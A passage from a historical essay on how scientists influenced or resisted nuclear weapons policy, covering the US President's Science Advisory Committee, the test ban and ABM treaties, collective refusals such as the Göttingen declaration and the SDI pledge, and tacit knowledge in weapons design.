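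By 2004 Khan's leverage came mainly from the damage a trial would have done to the government. The government would have had to prosecute a national hero who might have testified about which officers and politicians knew of the sales. How much those officials knew is still disputed. A confession and a pardon let Musharraf blame Khan alone and keep him quiet, and Khan avoided prison.

### Hymans on professional autonomy

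The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that a state can badly damage its weapons project by overriding its scientists, even if none of them leave. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he says such projects work best when scientists control technical decisions and can report problems honestly. Rulers who set impossible deadlines, promote favourites or jail critics demoralise their staff, who then hide failures. Hymans expects more of this interference in states with weak institutions, where little restrains the ruler.

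Hymans's article *Botching the Bomb* (2012) makes the same argument. It counts seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Iraq is one of the main examples. Saddam Hussein imprisoned two of its leading nuclear scientists around 1980, then released one to work on the bomb, but Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

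If Hymans is right, mistreated scientists can delay a project as much as a strike would, without having to organise one. But this gives them leverage only if the ruler recognises that mistreatment caused the delay, since a ruler who blames sabotage may respond with more arrests.

The Soviet project is an awkward case for Hymans, because it produced a bomb four years after Hiroshima under the supervision of the secret police. Hymans could reply that Kurchatov kept control of scientific policy, as Peierls notes. Beria frightened the physicists but mostly didn't interfere with their scientific work. The stolen American design also saved them time, so their speed is weak evidence of how well the system worked. North Korea is harder to explain. It tested a device far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb in 2017, under one of the world's most personal dictatorships.

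The slowdown after 1970 may also have other causes. Later projects were often in poorer countries, and suppliers had tightened controls on nuclear exports. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), a study of Iraq and Libya, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer put more weight on their leaders' inability to supervise complicated programmes. On that view, scientists with too little oversight can also waste years or pursue their own aims. Khan's autonomy did help Pakistan get a bomb, since his laboratory was enriching uranium by the early 1980s, but it also made it easier for him to sell the technology.

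## The President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957 to 1973

In 1958, the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended to President Eisenhower that the United States stop testing nuclear weapons, and by November it had. That same year, Sakharov failed to persuade Khrushchev not to hold more Soviet tests. The committee lasted from 1957 until President Nixon abolished it in 1973. Its members never threatened to withhold work, and a president lost nothing immediately by ignoring them, so their influence depended on his wanting their advice.

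### Sputnik and the White House

Truman had set up an earlier Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but never consulted it. Its members nearly resigned together, according to *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007). Eisenhower also made little use of it at first. In 1953 one of his aides told Vannevar Bush that the White House could always call in a scientist when it needed one, and Bush replied that generalists might not know when they needed one (Wang, 2018, *Science under the Trump Administration in Historical Perspective, Part I*).

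On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed only 84 kilograms, but its rocket could carry weapons a very long way. Eleven days later Eisenhower met the committee. Its chairman was Rabi, a friend from Eisenhower's time as president of Columbia University, where Rabi taught physics. Rabi asked for a presidential science adviser, and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a new committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower appointed Killian as adviser on 7 November and had the new committee in place by 1 December.

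Eisenhower had practical reasons to agree. Each armed service wanted its own missile programme, and he thought their claims about Soviet strength were exaggerated. He needed people with no programme to protect who could judge those claims. He also had to calm the public. According to a paper in the Ford Library's *Science and Technology Policy* file, he used the new arrangement to show that missiles and space were under firm control, and the scientists' prestige gave the White House a political "shot-in-the-arm".

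### Members, access and independence

Scientists disagreed about how to respond to Sputnik, and Eisenhower chose his advisers from one side. Teller wanted to greatly accelerate thermonuclear weapons work, while Rabi thought the United States was still ahead overall and should spend more on basic research and education. According to Zuoyue Wang's *Living in the shadow of Sputnik* (2007), Teller's rhetoric dismayed Eisenhower, who turned to Rabi's group.

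Ten of the new committee's 18 members, including Rabi and Bethe, had been at the October meeting. Herbert York joined them from Livermore. Neither Teller nor Lawrence was a member. Adler notes that experience in a wartime laboratory or a military summer study was a useful qualification for this kind of advising. The members therefore understood weapons and mostly knew each other. But Eisenhower had picked people whose views he already liked, so some of their apparent influence was simply agreement.

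Killian and his successor, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, could see Eisenhower easily and routinely attended National Security Council meetings. The committee also supervised specialist panels with several hundred scientists in all, according to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974). *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of the same book, describes how this network could carry news from junior officials and outside researchers past the bureaucracy to the top of the government. A president could learn that a project was in trouble before the agency running it wanted him to know.

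Most committee members worked at universities or companies, so an admiral or general who disliked their advice could not easily end their careers. They used this freedom to criticise impractical projects, including a nuclear-powered bomber that cost about $1 billion. Eisenhower valued this scepticism. He warned about a scientific-technological elite in his farewell address, but he assured his advisers that he meant the scientists who pushed for bombs.

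The historian Benjamin Wilson doubts that the advisers were so independent. According to Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability*, a summary of his 2025 book of that name, the scientists who advised the government and warned the public were also developing weapons and had a financial interest in the arms race. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette, in *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that they had shut out the possibility of more radical change. His account helps explain why they argued over particular weapons and rarely over whether the country should have a large arsenal, but it does less to explain why they opposed projects that would have brought their own profession more money.

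Eisenhower could now turn to Rabi, Bethe and Killian instead of Teller and Lawrence, the reverse of what Truman had done in 1950. The committee had influence because it made the president less dependent on other scientists.

### From the Geneva experts to the 1963 treaty

Fallout had turned nuclear testing into a political problem. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling drafted an appeal against testing with the biologist Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, who by then had a secure job in St Louis. Pauling presented it to the United Nations the following January with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries.

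Eisenhower was interested in a test ban, but Strauss, Teller and Lawrence had advised him against one. Early in 1958 Killian appointed a panel under Bethe to consider whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two arsenals compared, and what a ban would do to the American weapons laboratories. Killian, Rabi and Bethe told the president that American weapons were better and that a ban would preserve the lead. The committee recommended, with one dissenting vote, ending tests in principle and talking to the Soviet Union about monitoring. The argument that a ban would preserve the American lead was very different from Pauling's, and more useful to a president whose Joint Chiefs opposed a ban.

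In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to decide whether monitors could detect secret nuclear tests. James Fisk, a member of the committee, led the American delegation. After seven weeks the experts agreed that about 180 posts on land and at sea could detect most explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could also visit suspicious sites. Eisenhower then offered to negotiate a test ban treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn.

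The Western experts often expected to persuade their Eastern counterparts by logic, according to the political scientist Johan Holst, whom Adler cites. But American underground tests that autumn showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Then a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. Bethe accepted the calculation and had the awkward job of presenting it to the Russians. The Americans now cared more about on-site inspection, but Soviet leaders saw inspectors as spies. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Eisenhower left office without a treaty.

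Scientists at the Pugwash conferences kept looking for a way around the inspection problem. These private meetings had begun in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, and their main organiser was Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944. In September 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that would need no foreign staff. In December Khrushchev offered to accept three stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans would not go below seven inspections, so the idea did not produce a complete test ban.

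In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union had refused almost the same ban when the Americans and British proposed it a year earlier. The Cuban missile crisis, which took place in between, explains the change better than improved detection does, because a ban that allowed underground tests did not need inspectors. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Khrushchev's failure in Cuba persuaded him that confrontation had run its course. The American and Soviet governments also wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would be much harder for a country to develop once it had signed the treaty.

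The crisis explains the timing of the treaty, but not why the two governments had a draft ready to sign. Public anger about fallout gave them a reason to want a ban, and probably determined which tests it covered, since the treaty stopped those that caused most of the fallout. Pauling, who received the Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign, added to that pressure with his petition, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the wider protests. The committee's main contribution came earlier, when it gave Eisenhower a technical case for opening talks. Sakharov and his colleagues had also lobbied for the treaty on the Soviet side. Pugwash helped scientists from the two countries get to know each other, but its most specific proposal failed.

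The treaty did not limit the number of weapons or stop either country from designing new ones. France and China refused to sign it. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that it could increase the American advantage, because the United States was better at testing underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and the weapons laboratories were still resisting a complete ban decades later. Much of the public lost interest once most of the fallout was gone.

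### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

Relations between the scientists and the White House worsened under President Lyndon Johnson, partly because of the Vietnam War. The committee still did influential work outside defence. It had supported Rachel Carson's warnings about pesticides in 1963, and it published an early warning about climate change in 1965. But its members could not get Johnson to follow their advice on missile defence.

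An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Many of the advisers thought an attacker could defeat one cheaply by adding decoys and warheads. They also thought an ABM system could make a first strike more tempting. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles and defences that can stop 200. The defences hardly matter against a full attack, because 800 missiles get through. But if one country strikes first and destroys 700 of the other's missiles on the ground, the other can fire back only 300, and only 100 get through. Each country then has more reason to fear that the other will strike first.

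In January 1967 Johnson asked the past and present science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs whether a missile defence could protect the population from a Soviet attack. They all said no. Johnson also faced pressure for a system from Congress and the Joint Chiefs, and in September, despite this advice, McNamara announced a smaller one to defend against a Chinese attack.

Some of the scientists then took their case to the public. Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked out the design of the first full-scale hydrogen device, explained the weaknesses of missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Local scientists helped residents of Chicago and other cities oppose nearby missile sites. Nixon moved most sites away from cities in 1969, but his revised system survived in the Senate that August by only a single vote.

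In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country only two missile defence sites. Adler traces the treaty to an American epistemic community of physicists and strategists, including the economist Thomas Schelling. Leaders had no experience of a war between nuclear powers, so they relied on theories about how one might start. This community developed the theory that both countries were safer if neither could defend itself. In Adler's account, the American government made this its negotiating position and Soviet leaders eventually accepted it. Some Americans disagreed, including people who believed that a nuclear war could be won. William Borden, who later accused Oppenheimer of spying, had made a similar argument in a 1946 book.

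Cameron puts much less weight on the theory. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up in missiles, and Nixon wanted a defence system largely to bargain with. He saw from the one-vote margin how hard it would be to get money for new weapons after Vietnam, and by late 1970 he also badly needed a diplomatic success. The Soviet Union wanted to limit missile defences because American ones were more advanced. Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the deal, but in public he defended it with the arms controllers' arguments. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the treaty succeeded because it served supporters of disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time.

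Adler explains the content of the treaty better than its timing. Without some such theory, it would have seemed strange to restrict weapons that protect people while allowing so many that kill them. It did seem strange to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when McNamara pressed the argument on him in 1967. The Soviets may have changed their minds later because the theory had spread, as Adler says, but fear of a better American system would have led them to the same negotiating position.

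The theory probably did not guide Nixon either. His administration kept adding separately aimed warheads to its missiles and planned to have about 3,200 such warheads by 1977, although Schelling thought that kind of competition threatened stability. The scientists probably affected Nixon most directly through the Senate, where they helped turn a routine military programme into one that nearly lost a vote. That made the programme a poor basis for a long arms race.

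### Garwin and the supersonic airliner

The committee's other public quarrel with Nixon was over a supersonic airliner, which Kennedy had committed the government to developing in 1963. *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, describes how the plane's planned weight grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds and its expected sonic boom came to exceed the level accepted in the original proposal. Early in 1969 Nixon ordered one review by senior officials and another by outside experts under Garwin, then a committee member. Both reviews were unfavourable, and Garwin's panel recommended ending government support. Nixon went ahead with the project in September and kept Garwin's report secret.

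Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had signed the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb and had opposed the supersonic airliner in a letter in March 1969. A year later he told a congressman, "I am a soldier", and said he would support the president's decision. *Advice and Dissent* records that he also denied, in a letter to Congress, that Garwin's report was "highly critical". Nixon still replaced him that September.

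Congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned the report in public; he had not volunteered. His best-known point was that the airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. It would produce 125 decibels, against the 108 allowed for ordinary jets, and a 17-decibel difference means about 50 times the sound energy. He also wrote to newspapers and visited members of Congress who supported the plane.

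In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the airliner, and Congress ended the project a few months later. Garwin deserves only part of the credit. William Shurcliff, a physicist who had never advised the government on the project, had campaigned against sonic booms in his spare time since 1967, using only public information. The government's unfavourable review had reached Congress before the 1969 vote and had hardly changed it. Expert evidence became much more effective after the public began to care about noise, pollution and cost.

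Presidential advisers have to keep their advice confidential if they want the president to use it, but their authority comes from the public's respect for their expertise. The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?* describes this as a dilemma. DuBridge protected his relationship with the president but damaged his credibility, while Garwin did the opposite. Although Garwin's report stayed secret, the White House could reasonably see it as a problem that a confidential adviser was campaigning against it.

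### Why Nixon abolished the committee

Nixon announced in January 1973 that he would abolish the committee, as part of a plan to shrink the president's staff. Historians and participants have usually looked for other reasons.

Zuoyue Wang attributes the committee's abolition to the scientists' opposition to Nixon's policies. Rigden does too, singling out missile defence and the airliner, though he wrongly says that the committee's chairman denounced the plane in public. Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* instead presents the abolition as a response to the resignation of Edward David, DuBridge's successor, who was frustrated that Nixon would not listen to him. But Nixon could have replaced David if he had wanted scientific advice. David's complaint suggests that the advisory system had stopped working before Nixon closed it.

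Nixon's aides also suspected the committee of acting as a "science lobby" that steered public money to universities, according to *White House Office of S&T Policy*, a page from the museum directors' association CAMD. The page describes the committee as already in decline, burdened with administration and less involved in national security. David Beckler, a long-serving member of the committee's staff, thought it had been an unusually effective team under Eisenhower but became a collection of specialists once it recruited more people from industry, medicine and the social sciences.

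These explanations are mostly compatible. The public disputes gave Nixon a reason to want the committee gone, and its decline left him little to lose by abolishing it. Retaliation alone does not explain the decision very well, because almost two years had passed since the defeat of the airliner, and he could have removed individual critics more quietly. He could get technical advice from the Pentagon and from Henry Kissinger's national security staff, who were less likely to contradict him in public. *Cardinal Choices* (Herken 2000), a history of presidential science advising, describes presidents alternating between taking scientists' advice and resisting or ignoring it. Eisenhower had wanted advisers who would challenge the Pentagon, but Nixon had little use for them.

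Unlike Oppenheimer under Eisenhower, Garwin kept his clearance under Nixon and went on advising the government for decades. Nixon closed the committee instead, which ended the scientists' access to the White House without a security hearing against any of them.

Some of the science adviser's duties went to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, a research funding agency outside the White House. Zuoyue Wang says Nixon still wanted an adviser for international scientific affairs. In 1976 Congress and President Gerald Ford restored a White House science office, but not the old committee. President George H. W. Bush later created a successor to the committee, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Presidents still decided how much access their science advisers had. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a new missile defence programme without consulting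 his White House Science Council, and the physicist John Bardeen resigned from the council in protest.

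## Collective refusals of weapons work, 1957 to 1987

Bardeen resigned on his own. Other scientists tried refusing weapons work as a group, in West Germany in 1957, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969 and at universities across the United States in the mid-1980s. The West German government would have needed the scientists who refused if it had wanted to build a bomb, but American weapons programmes could manage without most of the Americans who refused.

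### The Göttingen declaration

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, which helped it join NATO and regain most of its sovereignty. Its physicists began reactor work the next year under a minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, whose main interest was defence. According to Elisabeth Kraus's history in Physik Journal (2007), Strauss let them see over evening wine that he wanted German nuclear weapons. When he became defence minister in October 1956, several of the physicists feared that a planned civilian reactor centre at Karlsruhe would turn to weapons work.

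That November the physicists wrote privately to Strauss and his successor as atomic minister, saying that none of them would help produce nuclear weapons and that they would speak out if the government planned to make or buy any. Strauss met them in January, berated them and threatened them with the treason law. He then told them that the government did not want a nuclear force under national control, but NATO's European members needed one. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker recalled that they left "silenced, but not convinced". Some of them thought the letter was enough and did not want to go public.

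On 5 April 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were just a further development of artillery. A week later, 18 scientists responded with a declaration explaining that each of these weapons could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They wanted West Germany to renounce all nuclear weapons, and said that none of them would help make, test or use such weapons. They offered to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

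The signers included four Nobel laureates (Sachse 2016, *Die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft und die Pugwash Conferences*). Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, was president of the Max Planck Society, the country's leading research organisation, and seven others ran institutes or departments there. A government that wanted its own bomb would have struggled to replace them, since they also taught the next generation of nuclear physicists. But nobody had offered them the work they were refusing, as three of them soon pointed out. They risked their standing with the ministers who paid for their reactors.

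Adenauer answered the same day that their advice to renounce nuclear weapons had nothing to do with science. But he wanted to end the dispute quickly because an election was due in September. On 17 April he met five of the signers, and they agreed on a joint statement. The government said it would not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask the scientists for help. Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in the election.

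The government still got nuclear weapons for its army. In May 1957 it secretly accepted an American plan to give NATO countries missiles and other delivery systems, with the warheads under American control. Parliament voted the following March to equip the forces with "the most modern weapons", and by 1963 the army had short-range missiles that could carry only nuclear warheads. In Emerson's terms, the government had found another supplier, so the army could have nuclear weapons even if the physicists refused to build a German bomb.

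The promise not to produce weapons mostly repeated the one from 1954, but the physicists had good reason to want it repeated. Geppert and Löttel (2025), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, report that in October 1956 Adenauer told his cabinet that West Germany should use Euratom, a planned European atomic energy body, to gain as quickly as possible the ability to make nuclear weapons. In one extract from the December minutes, he called for making them in West Germany, and his office later asked everyone who had the minutes to replace that page. Geppert and Löttel nevertheless doubt that he had a settled plan for a German bomb and think he wanted to keep the option open in case the United States stopped protecting the country.

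In *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), the German Physical Society credited the debate over the declaration with doing much to keep Germany from becoming a nuclear power. Sachse thinks the reservations of West Germany's allies mattered more, and later events support this view. Despite the April promise, Strauss negotiated secretly with France and Italy about making nuclear weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and ended the project. *Physik Journal* makes the narrower and more plausible claim that the declaration protected the physicists' own institutes from having to work on weapons.

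### The 1969 stoppage at MIT

Many of MIT's researchers depended on military money, and some of its laboratories worked on weapons. In late 1968, a group of students called for a research strike, mainly over the Vietnam War. Kurt Gottfried, a visiting physicist from Cornell, rewrote their statement into one he thought "might be acceptable to the more senior faculty", according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*. Fifty senior professors signed his version, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) warned that the misuse of scientific knowledge threatened humanity's existence, and said that the government's actions in Vietnam had shaken the signers' confidence in it. The signers wanted research to move away from weapons and towards social and environmental problems.

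Students and professors at MIT disagreed about whether to call the protest a strike. Inside Higher Ed reports that some found the word too confrontational. Many professors thought a strike would target the university as much as the government, according to a book review excerpted by Bunk. The two groups settled on a one-day research stoppage on 4 March 1969, with talks on science and the war. The professors, who had formed the Union of Concerned Scientists, then persuaded the administration to endorse the event as a day of reflection. The endorsement made it safer to attend but removed most of the pressure on MIT.

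About half of MIT's 7,400 students took part in the discussions, according to The Michigan Daily, and scientists held events at many other universities. The most important proposal from the MIT workshops was to stop giving academic credit for classified theses. *Public Statement*, by Cotton, Eagleson and other MIT professors, supported the aim of examining the consequences of research but opposed the stoppage. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, 80 of the 1,200 scientists worked double shifts to make up for the lost research.

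The participants gave up a day's work, much of it unrelated to weapons. If a hypothetical state lost 10 units for each month of delay, it would lose about a third of a unit from a one-day stoppage by the whole team. This is a fair criticism of the stoppage as bargaining, but the organisers wanted to start a debate.

Student protesters then turned to MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. In April 1969 students confronted MIT's president, Howard Johnson, about this work. Science and Revolution quotes a student newspaper report that one of them compared it to building gas chambers. After larger protests that autumn, MIT decided in 1970 to give up the laboratory. It became independent in 1973 as the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, named after its founder.

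The protesters had won a real concession from MIT by changing what it would run. But the Navy lost very little, because the engineers who designed its guidance systems had not refused to work. They carried on under a new employer and later worked on the Trident missile. MIT also kept Lincoln Laboratory, its other large military research centre.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative pledge

The missile defence programme that Reagan announced in 1983 became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. It paid for research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In the spring of 1985 its officials began recruiting university researchers and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. The officials described these inquiries as an overwhelming response from academics, which angered many of the programme's opponents.

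At Cornell, the postdoctoral researcher David Wright and the graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund drafted a pledge to "neither solicit nor accept SDI funds", and physicists at the University of Illinois organised a similar one. According to the text published by the American Physical Society, researchers who took part in the programme would lend it their institutions' names just as its supporters were trying to win over Congress. The signers were therefore withholding their endorsement as much as their labour. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that each application for funds implied an endorsement that no disclaimer could cancel.

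By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse SDI funding, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organisers counted majorities in 59 physics departments. Signers included the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson and Steven Weinberg. Giving up possible grants was a much smaller sacrifice for a theorist like Weinberg than for someone who built lasers.

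Scientists at industrial and government laboratories circulated a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. They did not pledge to refuse SDI money, because they had little control over who funded their work, and for some a pledge might have meant promising to resign. The programme depended much more on laboratory staff than on university physicists, but laboratory staff also had much more to lose by refusing.

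Simon Worden, an assistant to the SDI programme's director, acknowledged the signers' "strong feelings" but said that very little SDI work was basic research. He also believed that only a small percentage of technical people and engineers had signed. Physics Today reported that in the autumn of 1985, 53 of the 73 physicists on the Illinois faculty had signed, but the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who used SDI money for research on growing semiconductor crystals and did not think of it as work on shooting down missiles.

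The Pentagon could also put pressure on its critics. Donald Hicks, a senior defence official, told a Senate committee that he was not particularly interested in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims, "even for basic research". Scientists who signed the pledge had already given up SDI money, but many could have had other military grants to lose.

Some opponents of SDI disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restricting university research or pressuring colleagues. The Union of Concerned Scientists paid for a poll of 549 randomly chosen APS members. Respondents opposed deploying SDI systems by 62% to 23%, but supported basic laboratory research on them, which the pledge asked physicists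 to refuse, by 77% to 21%.

The universities made small concessions. Cornell required researchers applying to SDI to state in writing that the university did not allow classified work and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. In *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton argues that the organisers challenged military research at universities while presenting themselves in ways that fitted existing academic institutions. This approach probably made it easier for professors to sign, but it also meant the protest left SDI's main contractors alone.

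### The physicists' study of directed-energy weapons

The APS took a different approach to SDI. In November 1983 its council approved a study of directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. The Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, wrote to encourage an independent study, according to Physics Today, and the council hoped the panel would see classified information. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories co-chaired the panel. Five members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia, the Military Academy at West Point and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so the government could hardly dismiss the panel as outsiders who did not understand weapons.

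The panel published its 424-page report in April 1987. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, did not say that directed-energy weapons were impossible. They found that nobody yet knew enough to decide. Even in the best case, it would take at least ten years of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could work well and survive an attack. The panel estimated how far the main candidates had to go:

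| Device | Best performance so far | What missile defence would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times the power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser, which sends out ultraviolet pulses | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times the energy |
| Free-electron laser, at a wavelength of one micrometre | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Peak power of 100,000 to 1 million megawatts |

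The system would need more power, and it would also have to find missiles, aim accurately, tell warheads from decoys and protect its own satellites. The panel thought countermeasures might be easier and cheaper for the attacker to develop than the system's weapons.

Supporters of SDI attacked the estimate of ten years or more. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote a 70-page response in May. In *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), he and the panel's co-chairs argued over whether the panel had been too pessimistic. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* complained that the panel had not justified the estimate and had judged all of SDI from a study of one kind of weapon. The first complaint has some merit, because nobody could calculate how long such research would take. The second is less fair, since the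 panel said plainly that it had not reviewed interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them, or the system's cost and effect on arms control.

SDI's directed-energy office collected the report and responses to it. The office's director, John Hammond, said he supported "informed, vigorous debate" on how useful the weapons were and how long they would take to develop. Officials had told the pledge's organisers that the programme hardly needed them, but officials had to answer the panel's numbers because they concerned the programme's own technology.

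### What changed the programme

There is little sign in SDI's budgets that either the pledge or the APS study had a large effect. Congress cut Reagan's SDI request by about a fifth for 1985, before the pledge existed, by about a quarter for 1986, and by about a third for both 1987 and 1988. The pledge may have helped opponents in Congress argue for the deeper cuts, but a deficit-reduction law passed in December 1985 was also putting pressure on the whole budget. The cuts did not become deeper after the study. SDI's annual funding still rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to about $3.6 billion in 1988.

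The study probably made it harder to promise laser defences soon. But the Pentagon was already planning to start with interceptors, which the panel had not reviewed, so it could accept the findings and still push for an early system.

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory in return for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. In 1987, though, Congress blocked SDI tests that would violate the traditional interpretation of the 1972 ABM Treaty. The treaty, which earlier scientific advisers had helped make possible, therefore restricted SDI more directly than the boycott did.

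In February 1987 Sakharov, newly back in Moscow, argued publicly that the Soviet Union should stop making other arms agreements depend on limits to SDI. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and in December the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. Sakharov's advice may have helped, but dropping the condition removed a source of pressure on SDI.

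SDI shrank after the Cold War ended. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced its aim from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping a limited one, and the Clinton administration ended the programme under that name in 1993. By then it had cost about $30 billion.

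## Tacit knowledge and the replaceability of weapons designers, 1964 to the present

The SDI boycott did little harm partly because most of the people who signed the pledge did not work on the programme. The bomb designers at Los Alamos and Livermore should have been far harder to replace, because they were a much smaller group and few outsiders could match their experience. But the government kept building new weapons long after most of the wartime designers had left. No single designer was indispensable by then, although the government still depended on the laboratories.

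A laboratory can reduce its dependence on its founders by keeping manuals and drawings, which let newcomers reuse old decisions without finding the people who made them. Computer programs, which weapons designers call codes, also help by doing calculations that once took a roomful of people. Records of past tests let newcomers check their work, since a code that can't reproduce the results of past explosions is probably wrong about future ones. But someone still has to know when to distrust the manual or the code, so laboratories also train successors. In *Representing Time*, the anthropologist McNamara (2002) describes how novices at Los Alamos learned by helping senior staff design and test experimental devices, a cycle that could take up to five years.

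Manufacturers can sometimes build a skill into a machine. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories can now buy a machine that runs the reaction and train almost anyone to use it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

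In spring 1964, Livermore began an experiment to test whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. American officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever nation might be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a private research group, has collected the surviving records.

The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, and expected them to need a year. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had to avoid classified information and could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

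Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and held a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967. They then briefed government agencies around the country without knowing whether the design would have worked. After their last briefing, the weapons designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

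Three newcomers had designed a nuclear bomb on paper, a task that had occupied some of the world's best physicists during the war. They pointed out that, unlike those physicists, they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

But nobody built the device. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when the three wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A real programme would have had to build the equipment, find out why it failed and decide which measurements to believe. The team also had computer support from Livermore. Frank put its members in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The team assumed that their imaginary country already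 had the necessary factories. The report estimated that making the plutonium would require $60 million in facilities and several hundred staff.

The experiment may have exaggerated the difficulty in one respect. The team chose the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real Nth country's government might care more about quick results.

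Nautilus concludes that the obstacle to a bomb was nuclear material, not scientific know-how. The experiment supports this for a basic design but provides little evidence about the skill needed to build a bomb. Dobson and Selden themselves saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to pass on.

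### Can a country forget how to make the bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could in effect be "uninvented". Textbook physics would survive, but if nobody designed or made weapons for perhaps two generations, the people with the practical skill would die without passing it on. A later government would then have to reinvent much of the work. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

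Designers said that computer codes of up to a million lines still left out important physics, so they had to judge which approximations to trust. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's actual energy came within 25% of it. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Production staff relied on judgement too. In the late 1980s the plants sent Livermore 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

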